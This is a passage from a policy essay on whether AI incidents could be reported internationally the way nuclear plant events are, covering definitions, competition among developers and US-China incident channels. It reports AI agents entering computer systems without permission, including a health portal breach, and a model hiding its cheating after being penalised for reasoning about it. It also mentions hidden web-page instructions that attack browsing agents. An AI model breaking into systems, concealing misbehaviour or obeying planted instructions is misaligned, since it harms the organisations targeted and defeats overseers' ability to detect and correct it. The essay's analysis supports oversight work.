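An event like the Medicare breach is a hard test for any definition of a reportable AI incident, because it was clearly wrong but did little damage. The table applies several published criteria to it. The OECD endorsed the IRS rules in 1983 and now has definitions for AI incidents, which Ezell and colleagues quote.

| Criterion | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident": injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Probably not |
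| OECD "AI hazard": an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident | Probably |
| Ortega: an event that weakens a claim in a model's national security case | No, because the agent was internal |
| The American proposal to China: incidents that threaten national security | Doubtful |
| Triolo: an agent gains unauthorised access to websites in the other country | Yes, if the countries concerned had such an agreement |
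| Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington: serious physical or economic harm | No |
| IRS criteria of 1983, applied by analogy: near misses, and incidents with implications for similar facilities | Yes |

Triolo and Chan told VOA what they expected the United States and China to report to each other, so they were not proposing worldwide rules. Still, the answers differ so much that two honest co-ordinators could easily reach opposite decisions about the same breach.

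The IRS's reporting criteria were never precise either, and the system has survived. AI agencies could likewise begin with a loose list and let co-ordinators settle doubtful cases at their meetings. But countries might then report little, as many IRS members do.

The nuclear list had an advantage that no AI list has yet, because every plant has a licence that sets its operating limits and names the systems that must work. An engineer can therefore tell when a safety system has degraded even if nothing has happened. For most AI models, nobody outside the company has approved a description of what the safeguards are supposed to prevent. Ortega's national security case would supply that description, which is the best reason to want it even in a country that doesn't adopt the rest of his proposal. Until then, a rule that named concrete events, such as an agent entering a computer system without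 permission, would be easier to apply than one that required co-ordinators to judge harm.

### Whether one developer's lesson is useful to another

Nuclear plants use common equipment, but frontier developers each train their models somewhat differently and keep their methods secret. Developers also replace models within months, whereas reactors run for decades, so a lesson about one model's training could be obsolete before a co-ordinator had finished the report.

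Incidents reported in 2026 suggest that different AI models can fail in similar ways. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported that their agents broke into other companies' systems during safety tests, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). That four companies had the same problem within a short time suggests its causes are not peculiar to one model. A report from the first developer to notice could have prompted the others to check their own test environments.

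Ezell and colleagues' categories help explain which lessons would transfer. Hidden instructions in web pages threaten any developer whose agents browse the web, so other developers could act on a report of one such attack at once. Lessons are harder to generalise when the cause is a fault in the code that connects a model to its tools, or a developer's bad instruction, like the change in May 2025 that led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

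Faults in training are the hardest to share, because a company would have to reveal how it trains its models, but some are not specific to one model. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about how to cheat in its tasks. The penalty could lead the model to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. Another developer could use that finding without knowing anything else about the model. The finding came from published research, though, so it doesn't show that companies would include such findings in incident reports.

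Like nuclear plants, many of the organisations that AI agents break into are also similar to one another. Government portals around the world run similar software, so a weakness in one may exist in hundreds of others. For these organisations, an AI incident report would resemble the security notices that software companies already send to customers, which national cyber security agencies know how to distribute.

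### Few developers, and all of them rivals

The public digest of IRS reports omits the names of plants. This works, imperfectly, because there are so many. Suppose that each detail in an anonymous summary, such as the reactor type or the season, fits half of the remaining candidates. The number of details that a reader needs to identify one candidate out of N is then:

n = log₂ N

For the world's 415 reactors, n is about 8.7, so a summary could include eight such details and still leave some doubt. For the four companies that reported break-ins, n is 2, and adding six Chinese developers would raise it only to 3.3. In practice, a single detail would often be enough to identify the company, because the victim may already have gone to the press. Readers would recognise "an agent that entered an Australian health portal", for example, even if the summary didn't name OpenAI.

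The small number of AI developers would make no difference inside a restricted database, since IRS reports have always named the plant to registered users. It would affect the public digest, which would have to name the developers or cut the summaries until little remained but general advice. The NEA and IAEA avoid comparisons, but an AI digest could not, because any count of incidents divided among a handful of companies would in effect rank them.

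Competition gives frontier AI developers more reason to withhold incident reports than nuclear operators have. The fierce international competition that Findlay saw in nuclear power is mostly among the companies that build reactors, not those that run them. An electricity company in Spain loses no business if one in Japan reads about its clogged pipe. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers worldwide, so a rival could quote a developer's incident report to a hospital choosing between them.

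Aviation shows that competitors can share safety information, and competition has not stopped AI companies from disclosing serious failures of their own agents, even without the protection of a restricted system. But the Australian case shows that a company can disclose a failure late, to a recipient of its choice, and in as much detail as it likes. A developer may also fear that a full account would help others copy its methods. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of using the output of American models to train their own. China called the charge groundless. After that accusation, American developers would be unlikely to volunteer details of their training to a database that Chinese officials could search.

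The developers are also concentrated in few countries, since the United States and China make the most powerful models, according to the same article. In an AI system with about 36 members, like the IRS, these two would send nearly all the reports from developers and the other 34 would mostly read them. An IRS member receives far more reports than it sends, but the United States would send many and receive mainly China's, which it could get from China directly. The two governments with the most to report therefore have less reason than the others to join a worldwide exchange.

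Other countries could improve the exchange by reporting what AI agents do to the systems they target. If Australia had reported the breach to a co-ordinator in June, OpenAI would have received information it did not have, including whether the same agent had been active elsewhere. But such reports depend on victims noticing the intrusion, and Services Australia did not.

### Whether rival governments would share

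Rival governments belong to the same nuclear reporting system. The 2020 list of IRS members includes the United States, Russia, China and Iran, as well as hostile neighbours such as India and Pakistan. The agencies do not publish how many reports each country sends, so membership does not show how much rivals share. The list also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but no country appears to have left over politics in the decades before that.

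Nuclear event reports are easier to share than AI incident reports partly because they reveal less that another country could use. A foreign government that learns a drain was blocked can do little with the information except embarrass the country that reported it. But a full account of how an AI agent broke into a portal describes a technique that spies could use. American officials might even prefer not to tell a rival about a weakness in the rival's government systems, because US intelligence services could exploit it.

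The United States and China have tried to overcome this distrust before. At their first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, American participants wanted to discuss the loss of control of advanced systems. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese side treated the subject as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally suspects a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also blames the choice of delegates, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The two countries did agree in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of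 nuclear weapons.

Official talks then stopped for about two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents. She argued that practical co-operation should continue alongside competition. By the time she wrote, the mood in Washington had changed too, partly because the cyber abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed both capitals.

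On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House expected a wider dialogue on AI to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

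The channel has a narrower purpose than the IRS. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), an account of a speech on 10 November, Bessent describes it as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and says that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. That is close to the Early Notification Convention, which calls for a warning, not an explanation. Governments will warn a rival about an accident more readily than they will explain its causes, because the warning also protects the sender. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for espionage, so Washington would have good reason to say quickly that it was a mistake.

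The US government could say so only if it knew about the incident, and OpenAI took nearly twelve weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. The incident channel therefore depends on the domestic reporting that Triolo called for. The Chinese government would also have to believe the alert, which would be easier if it came with some of the evidence that an IRS report contains. Triolo thought the channel could last through periods of tension if both sides protected the sensitive information shared through it.

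Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more co-operation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent afterwards emphasised a different result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. There is no public sign yet that either government has sent an alert through the channel, or that the two have agreed what would require one.

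At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). A voluntary exchange of reports does not regulate anyone, and the United States has belonged to one for nuclear plants since the 1980s, so the remark does not necessarily rule out a similar exchange for AI. But it makes a treaty obligation like Article 19 very unlikely for now.

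Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the American and Chinese leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next steps. Countries were already exchanging nuclear event reports when the OECD Council endorsed the IRS. The two leaders, by contrast, have agreed on a channel before their governments have settled who will staff it or which companies must report to them.
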